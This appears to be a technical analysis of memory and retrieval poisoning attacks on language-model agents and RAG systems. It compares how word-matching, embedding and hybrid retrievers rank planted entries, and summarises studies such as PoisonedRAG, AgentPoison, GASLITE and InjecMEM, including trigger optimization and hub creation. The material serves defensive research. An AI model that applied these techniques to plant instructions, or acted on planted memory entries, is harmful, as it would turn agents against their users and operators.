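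Stemming reduces words to a common root before matching, so that "duplicate", "duplicates" and "duplicated" count as one word. The collections Spärck Jones used consisted of stems. If an attacker predicts the right word but in the wrong form, it counts as a full match with stemming and as no match without it. The root also occurs in more entries than any single form, which lowers its weight. Stemming doesn't link different words with similar meanings, so "duplicate" still doesn't match a customer's "charged twice".

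A retriever with a fixed vocabulary learns its words and weights from the store once and keeps them until someone refits it. If it uses TF-IDF, it ignores any word it hasn't seen, both when matching and when measuring length. The unique account number then no longer lowers the injected entry's score, which returns to 0.95. The 50 complaints about duplicates wouldn't change the weight of "duplicate" until the next refit. But an attacker who correctly predicts that customers will ask about a newly launched product gains nothing from including its name if the vocabulary predates the launch.

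### A stress test on document search

No published experiment appears to have varied an attacker's knowledge against an agent memory that searches by TF-IDF, so the refund example has no direct test. The closest agent studies varied other factors. *MemoryGraft* (2025) planted records in a memory that an agent searches by both BM25 and embeddings, and measured the share of retrieved records that were poisoned. *MemPoison* compared search methods for Mem0 and found less corruption in all six settings with embeddings alone than with embeddings and BM25 together. Yang and colleagues separated later tasks in the same domain as the planted text from tasks in other domains. This comes close to varying knowledge of the topic, but they compared whole memory systems and did not isolate the search method.

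The most direct evidence on word matching comes from document search. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and passes them to a language model. They measured only which documents were retrieved and ran no agent or language model on them, so their high figures are evidence about the retrieval rate and don't show whether an agent would act on the text.

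They used 623 queries from two public test collections, SciFact with 5,183 documents and NFCorpus with 3,633. For each query, they added up to five planted documents. Some contained only the query, and others contained the query followed by a payload, a short hidden instruction from a public benchmark. Control documents had harmless text of the same length in place of the payload. Three of the four retrievers need no pretrained model:

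- BM25.
- Latent semantic analysis (LSA), which compresses word counts into 64 dimensions so that words that tend to occur together end up close to one another.
- A hybrid that merges the rankings of the other two.

The fourth, BGE-small, is a pretrained embedding model with 33 million parameters.

The table gives results for five planted documents per query, each containing the query and a payload. Ranking quality is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Exposure is the share of queries for which at least one of the query's own planted documents reached the top ten.

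| Retriever | SciFact: ranking quality, clean and attacked | SciFact: exposure | NFCorpus: ranking quality, clean and attacked | NFCorpus: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.662, 0.255 | 100% | 0.308, 0.181 | 87.6% |
| LSA | 0.295, 0.119 | 100% | 0.221, 0.131 | 82.4% |
| Hybrid | 0.465, 0.183 | 100% | 0.267, 0.160 | 91.0% |
| BGE-small | 0.713, 0.271 | 100% | 0.345, 0.205 | 98.8% |

The attacker aimed all five documents, which made up 0.10% of SciFact and 0.14% of NFCorpus, at one known query. A single planted document was enough for full exposure on SciFact with the hybrid retriever. Adding four more mainly pushed relevant documents down in the results, and ranking quality fell from 0.328 to 0.183.

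Copying the query explains nearly all the damage to BM25. On SciFact, ranking quality was identical with and without the payload. On NFCorpus, the payload weakened the attack slightly, by 0.0039. Replacing the payload with harmless corpus text gave almost the same BM25 results. The added text affected the other word-based retrievers more. On NFCorpus, the payload partly undid the attack, restoring 0.045 of LSA's ranking quality and 0.038 of the hybrid's. Harmless text also shifted these rankings, so Sung and colleagues do not attribute the effect to malicious wording.

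The payload hurt the attack far less under BM25 than the six additional words did in the store of four-word entries. This is probably because the documents in these collections are much longer than a query with a short instruction attached, so the collections are more like the store of 20-word entries. The payload would probably hurt the attack more in a memory made of one-line facts, but nobody has tested this.

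Even a full copy failed to reach BM25's top ten for about one NFCorpus query in eight. Queries in that collection average only 2.48 usable words. When a query has one or two words, many genuine documents contain all of them, often several times, so a copy has little advantage.

Sung and colleagues also used the hybrid retriever to test attackers who know two or four words picked at random from the query. On NFCorpus, two words led to 84.8% exposure, but for more than half the queries those two words were the whole query. The 162 SciFact queries with at least eight usable words are more informative. Two words, about a fifth of the query, led to 39.5% exposure, and four words, about two-fifths, led to 89.5%.

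These figures may overstate how much partial knowledge helps a real attacker. The two or four words came from the actual query, so they were certain to match. An attacker who knows only the topic has to guess, and some guesses won't match. In the refund example, that attacker guessed three words correctly but missed the most important one.

A further test added the planted documents for all queries at once, five per query. On SciFact, this came to 1,500 documents, or 22.45% of the enlarged collection. BM25's ranking quality fell again, from 0.255 to 0.188, partly because documents planted for one query appeared in the results of another. Sung and colleagues had fixed BM25's vocabulary and weights on the clean collection, so the planted documents could not lower any word's idf. The results could differ in a store that updates its weights.

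A copied query contains an unusually large share of the query's words, so an obvious defence is to reject documents whose share is too high. Sung and colleagues tried this with the hybrid retriever, weighting each word by its idf. A threshold of 0.95 removed every full copy from the top ten, but on NFCorpus it also halved ranking quality when there was no attack, from 0.267 to 0.134. When the attacker used only four words of the query, planted documents still got through for 78.0% of SciFact queries. A threshold of 0.40 cut that to 5.3%, but search barely worked, with a ranking quality of 0.082 when there was no attack. The same problem would arise in the refund store. The genuine memory covers 70% of the query by idf weight, and the entry from the attacker who knows the task covers 60%. A threshold of 0.70, which the study also tested, would reject both the copied query and the genuine memory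 but let the task-level entry through.

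## How embedding search and hybrid search rank an injected entry

Embedding search is designed to compare texts by meaning instead of by words. An embedding model turns each entry and the query into vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The retriever then typically ranks entries by the cosine of the angle between each entry's vector and the query's, as TF-IDF does with its lists of word weights. But no single number in an embedding stands for a word, and training moves texts with related meanings close together even if their wording differs.

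### A match without a shared word

In the refund store, the injected entry that copied "customer duplicate invoice refund" scored zero when the next customer wrote "you charged my card twice, I want my money back". Suppose an embedding model uses only three numbers per vector and gives these invented values:

| Text | Vector | Cosine with the message |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's message | (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) | |
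| Genuine memory of a double charge | (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.99 |
| Injected entry on duplicate invoices | (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.98 |
| Memory of the cracked kettle | (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) | 0.35 |

The injected entry now ranks a close second, so a retriever that returns three entries will include it. The attacker had to know that customers complain about double billing, but not how they phrase the complaint.

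Genuine entries benefit in the same way. If the store held two more memories about double charges, each scoring 0.99, the injected entry would drop out of the top three. The attacker therefore needs to know less vocabulary but may face more competition from genuine memories on the same topic.

### Five texts among millions

PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack by Zou and colleagues, shows how much an attacker gains from knowing a question's exact wording and how much from knowing the retriever's internals. They chose 100 questions from each of three public collections and had GPT-4 write five short texts per question supporting a false answer. The retriever, an embedding model called Contriever, returned five texts for each question.

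The study includes three versions of the planted texts. One version contains only the false texts. The black-box version puts the target question in front of each text. The white-box version uses the retriever's parameters to adjust that opening so that the whole text scores as more similar to the question.

For each version in the table, "places" is the average share of the five retrieved texts that were planted, and "success" is the share of questions to which the language model, PaLM 2, gave the attacker's answer.

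| Collection | Genuine texts | False texts alone: places, success | Black-box: places, success | White-box: places, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 48%, 69% | 96%, 97% | 100%, 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99%, 100% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 36%, 57% | 89%, 91% | 94%, 90% |

Even without the question at the start, the false texts took between a third and nearly all of the places. These shares somewhat overstate what an attacker who knows only the topic could achieve, because GPT-4 had the exact question when it wrote the texts. Adding the question at the start roughly doubled the texts' share of places on Natural Questions and more than doubled it on MS-MARCO. Access to the retriever then added at most five percentage points.

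The black-box and white-box results are close because a text that opens with the exact question is already very similar to it, whichever embedding model compares them. Across three retrievers, the black-box texts took between 89% and 100% of the places, so a white-box attacker had little left to gain. Zou and colleagues suspect that adjusting the words, as the white-box attack does, slightly distorts the text's meaning, and that an intact question makes the language model more likely to give the false answer. Either effect could explain why the black-box version did better on HotpotQA.

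How much white-box access helps an attacker also depends on how the retriever measures similarity. Zou and colleagues' main experiments used the dot product, which, unlike cosine similarity, is not divided by the vectors' lengths. An attacker can therefore raise it by making a vector longer as well as by turning it towards the query. When Zou and colleagues switched to cosine similarity, the white-box texts took fewer places in the search results than the black-box ones on two of the three collections (76% against 93% on MS-MARCO). Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also found the dot product more vulnerable, particularly to white-box attacks, and suggest that the lack of correction for length gives attackers more freedom.

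### When the question changes

The black-box attacker does almost as well as the white-box one only when the planted question matches the real one. To test a possible defence, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase each target question five ways before the search, while the planted texts stayed the same. On Natural Questions, the black-box texts' share of places in the search results fell from 96% to 83%, and the white-box texts' share fell from 100% to 94%. On MS-MARCO, the shares fell from 89% to 70% and from 94% to 80%. The copied question still worked for most paraphrases, as one would expect from embedding search, but the advantage of knowing the retriever grew from 4 to 11 percentage points on Natural Questions and from 5 to 10 on MS-MARCO.

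An agent can change the query by itself. Zou and colleagues also attacked an agent that reasons in steps and writes its own search requests, and black-box success fell to 72%, 58% and 52% on the three collections. They don't isolate the cause, but the attacker knew the user's question and not what the agent would search for. Zhang and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG and other attacks also succeeded less often against a system that rewrites each message using the conversation so far, which they attribute to the rewriting.

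Zhang and colleagues also repeated the original attack with a newer language model, GPT-4o-mini, and their own set of 100 questions. On Natural Questions, the black-box version succeeded 62% of the time and the white-box version 64%, well below the 97% reported in 2024. Retrieval hardly changed, with planted texts taking 96% of the places in both versions, so the drop came mainly after retrieval. Zhang and colleagues think the newer model is the likely reason.

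Competition from correct texts made a much larger difference. Two expanded versions of each collection included more texts that give the correct answer. In the medium expansion of Natural Questions, the black-box texts took 48% of the places and succeeded 11% of the time. In the large expansion, they took 19% and succeeded 3% of the time. White-box access helped only slightly, with success rates of 15% and 5%. The memory of an agent that has handled hundreds of double charges may resemble the expanded collections more than the original ones, but only if its entries agree with one another as the added texts do.

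### A trigger with its own region

In AgentPoison, a 2024 attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker doesn't know the question but can count on it containing a trigger phrase. This attack relies much more on the retriever, because the attacker uses the embedding model's internals to choose the phrase.

The attacker chooses the trigger with two main aims. Adding it to a query should move the query's vector far from the clusters of ordinary entries, and queries containing it should have vectors close to one another, regardless of their other text. If the trigger achieves both, these queries fall in a region of the vector space that contains only the injected records, which include the same trigger, so the entries nearest to any triggered query are the attacker's. Queries without the trigger are unaffected and retrieve ordinary entries.

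The experiments covered three agents, each with two language models and two types of retriever:

| Agent | Entries in memory | Injected records | Triggered queries that returned only injected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | About 23,000 | 20 | 78.0–84.4% |
| Question answering | About 10,000 | 4 | 58.4–66.7% |
| Health records | 700 | 2 | 96.7–100% |

Averaged over all settings, about 63% of triggered queries ended in the intended harm. The health-records agent began with four memories, but nearly every attack that Chen and colleagues compared succeeded against a memory that small, so they enlarged it to 700. Two poisoned records in 700 is almost 0.3%, above the paper's stated upper limit of 0.1%.

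Chen and colleagues also tested the method without the part that is meant to move triggered queries away from ordinary entries. Retrieval fell from 80.0% to 57.4% for the driving agent, from 65.5% to 25.5% for question answering and from 98.9% to 65.6% for health records. Knowing how the model arranges texts therefore mattered far more here than in PoisonedRAG, where the attacker could copy the question.

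Rewriting the query can also damage a trigger. When a language model rephrased the whole query before retrieval, the retrieval rate on the health-records agent dropped to 34.0%, though it held up well on the other two agents. Zhang and colleagues adapted AgentPoison to make a question-answering system refuse to answer. The attack worked for 99% of triggered queries on Natural Questions, but for only 48% when the system paraphrased them. With the medium expansion of the collection, success fell to 5%, and hardly any of the retrieved texts were planted ones. The trigger is only part of the query, so genuine texts that closely match the rest of it can presumably still outrank the planted texts.

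### Tuning on one retriever and attacking another

White-box access would matter less if an attacker could tune planted text on a public model and use it against an unknown one. Chen and colleagues tested their triggers across five open embedding models and against an OpenAI model they could reach only through its interface. They report that triggers generally carried over well, but better between models with the same kind of training. Some models learn by comparing matching and non-matching texts, and others learn together with a language model that uses the search results. Chen and colleagues suggest that a region of the embedding space that is unusual for one model will probably be unusual for another that learned from similar data.

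Later studies mostly agree that tuning carries over but loses some of its effect:

- Shao and colleagues found lower retrieval success when they moved planted text from one retriever to another, including three OpenAI models, but the attack still worked.
- *MemVenom* (2026), which attacks web agents whose memories include images, reports the best results on the image retriever used for tuning and weaker but substantial results on others.
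- *Confundo* (2026) found that tuning on one embedding model mainly helped against the same model. Tuning on three at once also raised success against retrievers outside the set, among them BM25 and a hybrid engine.

A trigger may also have to work in a store the attacker has never seen. *MemPoison* tuned triggers on one set of conversations and reports high retrieval rates for personal, medical and financial agents. It attributes this to embedding models using their vector space unevenly, which leaves distinct regions that ordinary texts on any subject rarely occupy.

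*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* reports that planted text remained effective on memory systems and agent frameworks it had not been tuned on. The experiment used the same embedding model throughout, so it did not test transfer to a new retriever.

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) reports the clearest failure of transfer. Documents tuned for other collections never appeared in the search results for a security vendor's library of 156,777 documents, but those tuned with the library's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three scenarios. The failed documents were written for both a different collection and a different embedding model, so the test cannot separate the effects of the two. It also covered only three scenarios.

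### Union, mixture and rank fusion

In hybrid search, whether an injected entry is retrieved can depend on how the system combines word matching with embeddings. Suppose an injected entry scores 0.9 on embeddings and 0 on word matching, while a genuine entry scores 0.6 on both.

A union runs the two searches separately and returns everything that either one finds. It returns the injected entry if the entry's embedding score of 0.9 is among the k best, even though its keyword score is zero.

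A mixture adds the two scores with a weight α on embeddings:

score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × word score

At equal weights, the injected entry scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45, and the genuine entry scores 0.60. The injected entry outranks the genuine one only when α exceeds two-thirds. At α = 0.7, for example, it scores 0.63. An attacker who knows the query's words can avoid this penalty, since an entry that scores 0.9 on both measures gets 0.9 at any weight.

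The third method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each entry's position in the two lists, not its scores. It adds 1 / (60 + rank) from each list. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an entry ranked third and seventh gets 0.0308 and beats an entry ranked first and hundredth, which gets 0.0226. An injected entry that ranks first in the embedding results but is missing from the keyword results gets 1/61, or 0.0164. Any entry in the top 61 of both lists would beat it. Yet rank fusion gives little protection against an entry that copies the query, because the copy ranks high in both lists. Sung and colleagues' hybrid retriever used rank fusion and still returned a planted copy for nearly every query.

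### MemoryGraft and the union

*MemoryGraft*, published in December 2025, describes an attack on a GPT-4o data analysis agent that retrieves the union of the top three records by BM25 and the top three by embedding similarity. The attacker's file causes the agent to build a memory of 110 records, 10 of which recommend unsafe shortcuts such as skipping validation. The attacker words these 10 records like everyday tasks and doesn't tune them to the embedding model.

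Over 12 handwritten test queries, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (47.9%) were poisoned, though poisoned records made up 9% of the memory. The paper argues that taking the union of the two searches' results strengthens the attack considerably, because a poisoned record needs to rank well in only one search.

The argument is sound in principle, but the experiment doesn't test it, because it doesn't compare the union with BM25 or embeddings alone. The totals also suggest that the union made a modest difference. Two searches with three results each could return up to 72 records over 12 queries, and the agent retrieved 48. If both searches always returned three records, the two lists shared about two per query on average, so the union added only about one record to what a single search would have found. The paper counts retrieved records, not the agent's later actions, and lists the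 small, handmade set of records as a limitation.

### Semantic Chameleon and the mixture

Thornton's March 2026 study tests hybrid search. For each query, the retriever rescales the embedding and keyword scores to run from 0 to 1, then adds them with weight α. The attacker plants two documents, one containing the harmful instructions and the other a mostly harmless companion, and replaces up to 15% of their tokens to tune the wording to an embedding model. Thornton counts "co-retrieval" when both documents reach the top five, and overall success when they also stay out of the results for most harmless queries.

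Thornton ran 50 such attacks on 67,941 posts from a security forum. With embedding search alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 attacks (38%). With hybrid search, no pair did at α = 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. He attributes this to the tuning, which raised the embedding score without adding the query's words, so posts with both ranked higher.

This result doesn't conflict with *MemoryGraft*, because a union would have admitted any document that reached the top of the embedding list. But the fall from 38% to zero overstates how much harm the mixture prevented. By Thornton's stricter measure of overall success, only three of the 50 attacks had worked against embeddings alone. Co-retrieval also requires both documents, so the comparison doesn't show whether the harmful one was sometimes retrieved alone. Nor do zero successes in 50 attacks rule out a low success rate, since even if the true rate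 were 6%, all 50 would fail about one time in twenty.

The protection also depended on the collection. In 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, both documents reached the top five every time, with or without BM25. Thornton records these attacks as failures because harmless queries also retrieved the documents, but an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed could count them as successes. In *MemPoison*'s comparison on Mem0, adding BM25 to embeddings increased corruption, which is another reason not to treat hybrid search as a defence in itself.

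### An attacker who aims at both scores

Thornton next had the attacker optimize the planted documents for both closeness in the embedding space and overlap with the query's own words. In 25 trials, the planted documents contained all of the query's keywords on average, and both documents ranked in the top five in every trial at every weight α. Overall success was 20% at α = 0.7, 36% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.3.

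An attacker who targeted both scores did better against hybrid search than the original attacker did against embeddings alone. Co-retrieval rose from 38% to 100%, and overall success rose from 6% to between 20% and 44%. Part of the rise may come from the smaller collection, because the new trials used a sample of 2,000 forum posts, which offered far less competition than the full 67,941. Thornton concludes that hybrid search still makes the attack harder, but this conclusion compares the 38% co-retrieval rate for embeddings alone with the 20% to 44% overall success rate for hybrid search, which are different measures.

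Thornton had earlier tried inserting keywords at five densities, up to 15% of a document's tokens, and tested each density at five weights, but none of these tests produced a co-retrieval. Some of the keywords came from the query, so it is unclear why this failed when the combined objective always worked. The size of the collection could be the reason, but the study doesn't test that.

The trials also don't show how much knowing the mixture's weight, α, helps an attacker. The attacker's objective included α, and no trial withheld it. The clear difference between the failed and successful attacks was that the successful ones used the query's words, which an attacker can do without knowing α. Thornton recommends a weight of 0.5 or less on embeddings, but in his own trials the attacker who aimed at both scores succeeded least often at 0.7, which also stopped all 50 of the original attacks.

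## Knowing the exact question, the topic or almost nothing

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker wrote the planted text for a query they already knew. A real attacker is more likely to know that customers will complain about double billing than to know the exact sentence the next customer will type. An attacker who knows only the topic has to plant an entry that scores well against many possible queries.

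### One entry against many queries

Suppose the attacker has n sample queries with vectors q₁ to qₙ and plants an entry with vector p. All the vectors have length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine. The entry's average similarity to the queries is

(1/n) Σ qᵢ · p = ((1/n) Σ qᵢ) · p = m · p

where m is the mean of the query vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif build their attack on this identity. The attacker doesn't have to compare the entry with each query, only with the single vector m. Since p has length 1, m · p is largest when p points in the same direction as m, and it then equals the length of m.

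That length depends on how similar the queries are to one another:

|m|² = (1/n²) Σ qᵢ · qⱼ = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r

The sum runs over all pairs, including each query paired with itself, and r is the average cosine similarity between two different queries. With many queries, the 1/n term becomes negligible, and the highest possible average is about √r.

If complaints about double billing have an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with one another, one entry can average 0.8 against all of them. If all customer messages to the shop have an average similarity of 0.09 with one another, no entry can average more than 0.3 against them.

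Knowing the topic can be enough because of the square root. A genuine memory of one double charge might be about as similar to a new complaint as two complaints are to each other, which is 0.64. An entry aimed at the middle of the topic has an average similarity of 0.8, the square root of 0.64, so it is closer to the new complaint than the typical genuine memory is, without matching anyone's wording.

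To be retrieved, however, the central entry must beat the k-th best memory for each query, not just the typical one. A store with three hundred memories of double charges probably holds a few that closely resemble any new complaint and score 0.9, outranking the central entry. The attacker may also find it difficult to write text whose vector points in the right direction.

Planting more entries helps when the queries fall into groups. Suppose there are two equally large groups, with an average cosine of 0.64 within each group and zero between them. Over all the queries, r is 0.32, so the average cosine between a single entry and the queries can be at most 0.57. Two entries, one for each group, can each average 0.8 within their own group. An attacker can therefore partly make up for knowing less about the queries by planting more entries.

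### Nine retrievers at three levels

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine embedding models on MS-MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search queries. Each planted passage opened with a fixed hostile message, and their attack, GASLITE, used the retriever's weights to choose the rest of the text. The attacker had these weights at every level of knowledge about the queries. An attack on a query succeeded if at least one planted passage reached the top ten results.

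In the "knows all" setting, the attacker planted one passage for each of 50 known queries. Every passage ranked first for its query on all nine retrievers.

In the "knows what" setting, the queries were about one of eight subjects, such as Harry Potter, mortgages or vaccines. The attacker saw half of the queries on that subject, and the results come from the other half. In the "knows (almost) nothing" setting, the attacker had a sample of 25,000 queries on all subjects, and the test used about 7,000 others.

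| Retriever | Similarity measure | Topic known, 1 passage | Topic known, 10 passages | Almost nothing known, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
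| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

With the median retriever, an attacker who plants one passage succeeds on 100% of queries they know exactly, but on only 29% of unseen queries when they know just the topic. Planting ten passages raises success on those unseen queries to 61%. An attacker who knows almost nothing about the queries succeeds on only 9.5%, even with 100 passages. The collection holds 8.8 million passages, so 100 is about one in 88,000.

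Many of the attacks that missed the top ten still reached the top 100. With ten passages on a known topic, at least one reached the top 100 for nearly every query on every retriever. On E5, the attacker who knew almost nothing reached the top ten for 9.5% of queries and the top 100 for 56%. An agent that returns only three to five entries is harder to attack than one that returns ten. But an agent's memory may hold thousands of entries instead of millions, so the planted entry competes with far fewer others. The MS-MARCO figures could therefore be too high or too low for an agent.

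To check whether the held-out queries were easy because they resembled the attacker's sample, Ben-Tov and Sharif took two subjects and kept only the 30% of test queries least similar to any query in the sample. Success fell from 64% to 57% for iPhones and from 72% to 59% for mortgages, so most of the effect remained.

They also replaced the real sample with about 250 queries per subject that a language model had invented. This sometimes worked about as well as real queries, but the results depended heavily on the quality of the invented ones. The language model had three example queries to imitate. An attacker with only the refund shop's product page would have to make those up.

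### Why retrievers differ so much

The ceiling of √r applies only when vectors have a fixed length. Under the dot product, an entry whose vector points roughly towards the queries can score higher on all of them if the vector is longer. This happened with Contriever, where planted passages had much longer vectors than ordinary ones, and one passage was enough for almost every query on a topic.

The other two dot-product models, ANCE and mMPNet, were no easier to attack than several cosine models. ANCE normalizes its output in the last step, which probably limits how long its vectors can be. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open what protects mMPNet.

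Contriever's weakness also affects how to read PoisonedRAG, which used it in the main experiments and found that access to the retriever's weights helped little once the attacker had the exact question. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried copying the question into the passage. The passage reached the top ten for 96% of queries on Contriever but for only 31% to 90% on the other eight models, while GASLITE reached 100% on all of them. Their hostile message was also unrelated to the question, whereas PoisonedRAG's texts appeared to answer it, and access to the weights helps an attacker much more when the message is off topic.

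Among the cosine models, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that those that spread texts less evenly over their vector space tended to be easier to attack. E5 is one of these uneven models and gives even unrelated texts high similarity. A toxic statement had an average cosine of 0.69 with unrelated search queries in E5, compared with 0.02 in MiniLM. A high r raises the ceiling for a planted entry, but it can also raise the scores of genuine entries, so the formula alone doesn't predict that uneven models are easier to attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif present the link as a correlation and leave its cause to future work.

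They also calculated how well an ideal attack would do if it could place vectors exactly at the means of 100 groups of queries, without needing text that matched them. With almost no query knowledge, the ideal attack reached 1.3% of queries on MiniLM, close to the 0.9% reached with real text. It reached 47% on E5, compared with 9.5% for real text, and 81% on Arctic, compared with 18.6%. MiniLM's resistance therefore came from where its queries lie, and an attacker with a better method of writing text would gain little. E5 and Arctic resisted mainly because suitable text was hard to find, which offers less assurance.

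Newer models are also vulnerable. With ten passages on a known topic, the attack reached 43% of queries on Qwen3-Embedding and 53% on GTE-ModernBERT. Stella, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was more resistant, at 20%.

Success also depends on the collection being searched. On Natural Questions, which has 2.7 million passages, the attacker who knew almost nothing reached 45% of queries on E5 and 41% on ANCE, but under 4% on MiniLM. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the higher figures to MS-MARCO's harder mix of queries, but the smaller collection may also have helped. They also tested whether passages prepared from general web searches worked on specialized sets of questions, including one on finance and one on scientific claims. Success was notably higher on these narrower sets. Similarly, an attacker who prepared for no particular topic could do well against an agent that gets questions about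 little except refunds.

### Topic knowledge without the retriever's weights

On MS-MARCO, an attacker who knew only the topic needed the retriever's weights to succeed often. Ten passages filled with sample queries were retrieved for about 1% of unseen queries on average, compared with 61% for GASLITE, which uses those weights. Passages tuned on one model rarely worked on models outside its family, and they transferred less well when the target queries were broader. An attacker who knows less about the queries therefore needs to know more about the retriever, at least when the corpus holds millions of passages.

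Agent memories are smaller, and two attacks on them succeed without access to the retriever's weights. The first, InjecMEM by Tian and colleagues, takes a single interaction. They distinguish a narrow topic, such as backache, from a broad domain, such as health, and use the harder broad setting in their main experiments.

Tian and colleagues filled MemoryOS, a layered memory system, with conversations from 19 domains, planted the record, and then sent about 50 questions on the target domain. Between questions they added conversations on other subjects. The table shows the average retrieval rate across domains for a record written to cover the domain broadly and for an ordinary paragraph about the domain.

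| Planted record | First question | First 10 questions | First 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad coverage of the domain | 61.4% | 42.6% | 35.4% |
| Ordinary paragraph on the domain | 58.1% | 25.2% | 8.8% |

The two planted records perform almost equally well at first, but their results diverge as the memory accumulates genuine exchanges on the subject, which compete with them. The record with broad coverage is closer to the middle of the domain, so it remains a fair match for many questions, while the ordinary paragraph matches fewer and is displaced by genuine records. In the refund shop, a planted entry about damaged goods would likewise compete with another genuine entry each time a customer reported a broken vase.

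When the memory held real conversations from a public collection instead of invented ones, the first question retrieved the record 65% of the time in health and 60% in finance, so the results don't depend on the invented data. Retrieval averaged 46.5% on MemoryOS and 37.2% on MemGPT, another memory system.

When MemoryOS retrieved the record, the agent gave the attacker's chosen output 76.6% of the time. The overall rate, including cases where the record was not retrieved, was 35.6%. To write text that produced this output, the attacker needed the language model's weights. Text tuned on the 7-billion-parameter version of a Qwen model worked 78.4% of the time on that version but never on the 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Tuning on two sizes together raised success on those versions to 36.8% and 64.2%, respectively. An attacker who knows only the topic of the questions may therefore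 still need detailed knowledge of the model that answers them.

The second attack, PipePoison, comes from *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*. The attacker knows only the topic of the later request and practices on their own agents before placing text in outside content. The study used 300 tasks and 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system. Each victim's memory held 1,000 genuine entries, including the correct answers, and returned five entries per search.

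When the attacker rehearsed on the same kind of agent as the victim's, the averages were:

- The memory kept the attacker's aim in 76.1% of cases.
- It returned an entry derived from the planted text in 94.2%.
- The agent ended up doing what the attacker wanted in 73.4%, compared with 0.35% without any poisoning.

The retrieval rate is higher than the storage rate because the paper counts any entry derived from the planted text, even one that has lost its harmful part. The last figure covers all three steps and is almost as high as the storage rate, so most of the failures probably happened when the memory was written. Not knowing the exact question reduced this attacker's success only slightly.

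Retrieval may be so much higher in PipePoison than in InjecMEM because the subjects were narrower. PipePoison's attacker might aim at requests for stock recommendations, while InjecMEM's aims at all of finance. InjecMEM's figures also cover up to 50 successive questions, during which competing memories build up. PipePoison's attacker could also revise the text after each failed rehearsal. The two studies differ in too many ways to say how much each of these differences contributes.

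The PipePoison study also shows that preparing text for a whole topic can make it less likely to be stored. In a preliminary test of four earlier attacks on four memory systems, changes meant to improve retrieval lowered the average storage rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. Planted text was retrieved 93.1% of the time when placed directly in memory, but only 77.9% of the time after the memory system had rewritten it for storage. Words chosen to match the topic's queries can crowd out the harmful instruction, or disappear when the system summarizes the text.

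The attack did slightly worse when the attacker had rehearsed on different systems from the victim's. It succeeded in 66% to 69% of cases on agents that shared some components with the rehearsal agents, compared with 71% to 72% on agents included in the rehearsal. On agents with entirely unseen components, the paper reports that the attack beat the best earlier one by 16 percentage points. Some of the paper's transfer tests change the embedding model as well as the memory system.

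### Preparing for every topic at once

POISONCRAFT, by Shao and colleagues, is meant to get a particular website recommended whatever the user asks. Its attacker has the retriever's weights and a sample of queries, but no single topic to target.

The attack sorts the sample queries by topic, divides the planted documents among the topics in proportion to the number of queries on each, and tunes each document to a batch of queries on one topic. In effect, Shao and colleagues run many topic-level attacks at once. Their attacker doesn't know which topic the next user will raise but does know roughly how often each one comes up. If users ask about a topic missing from the sample, no document targets it.

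This requires far more planted text. The attacker supplies up to 0.5% of the collection, or 5,000 documents per million, which is about 440 times the share in GASLITE's largest attack. Shao and colleagues report that POISONCRAFT outperformed earlier attacks across several collections, retrievers and language models. In an agent's memory of 5,000 entries, 0.5% would be 25 entries, which an attacker with access to the database could plausibly add. This would be much harder for an attacker who must get each entry in through a separate conversation or web page.

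### Entries that match nearly everything

Some points in an embedding space, called hubs, are close to an unusually large number of others. If the refund agent's store contains a hub, the retriever may return it for queries about a cracked vase, a late parcel and a forgotten password. Hubs can arise without an attacker, because a text near the overall mean of the queries tends to be closer to each of them than other texts are. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that their attack is in effect an attempt to create hubs, since it moves planted passages towards that mean.

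The results suggest that a hub for one topic is much easier to make than a hub for everything. With cosine similarity, unrelated queries have a low r and therefore a low ceiling. Even 100 passages reached fewer than one in five queries. Contriever is the exception because long vectors raise the ceiling.

These figures may understate the risk to a small memory. A top-k search returns k entries even when none of them fits well, unless the system sets a minimum score. If a customer asks about something the refund agent has never handled, no genuine memory scores highly, so the search can return a mediocre match. It could therefore return a hub for every unusual question, even if that hub ranks below a good memory when a customer asks about a double charge.

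### Filtering planted entries

One way to stop manufactured hubs is to check entries before adding them to the store. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested two such checks, each set leniently enough to let every genuine passage through.

The first check measured the length of each vector, which catches passages that exploit the dot product. It removed GASLITE's passages on Contriever-MS. When the attacker revised the passages to keep their vectors shorter, success was 9.6% with the filter, compared with nearly 100% without it. The check doesn't help when retrieval uses cosine similarity, which ignores length.

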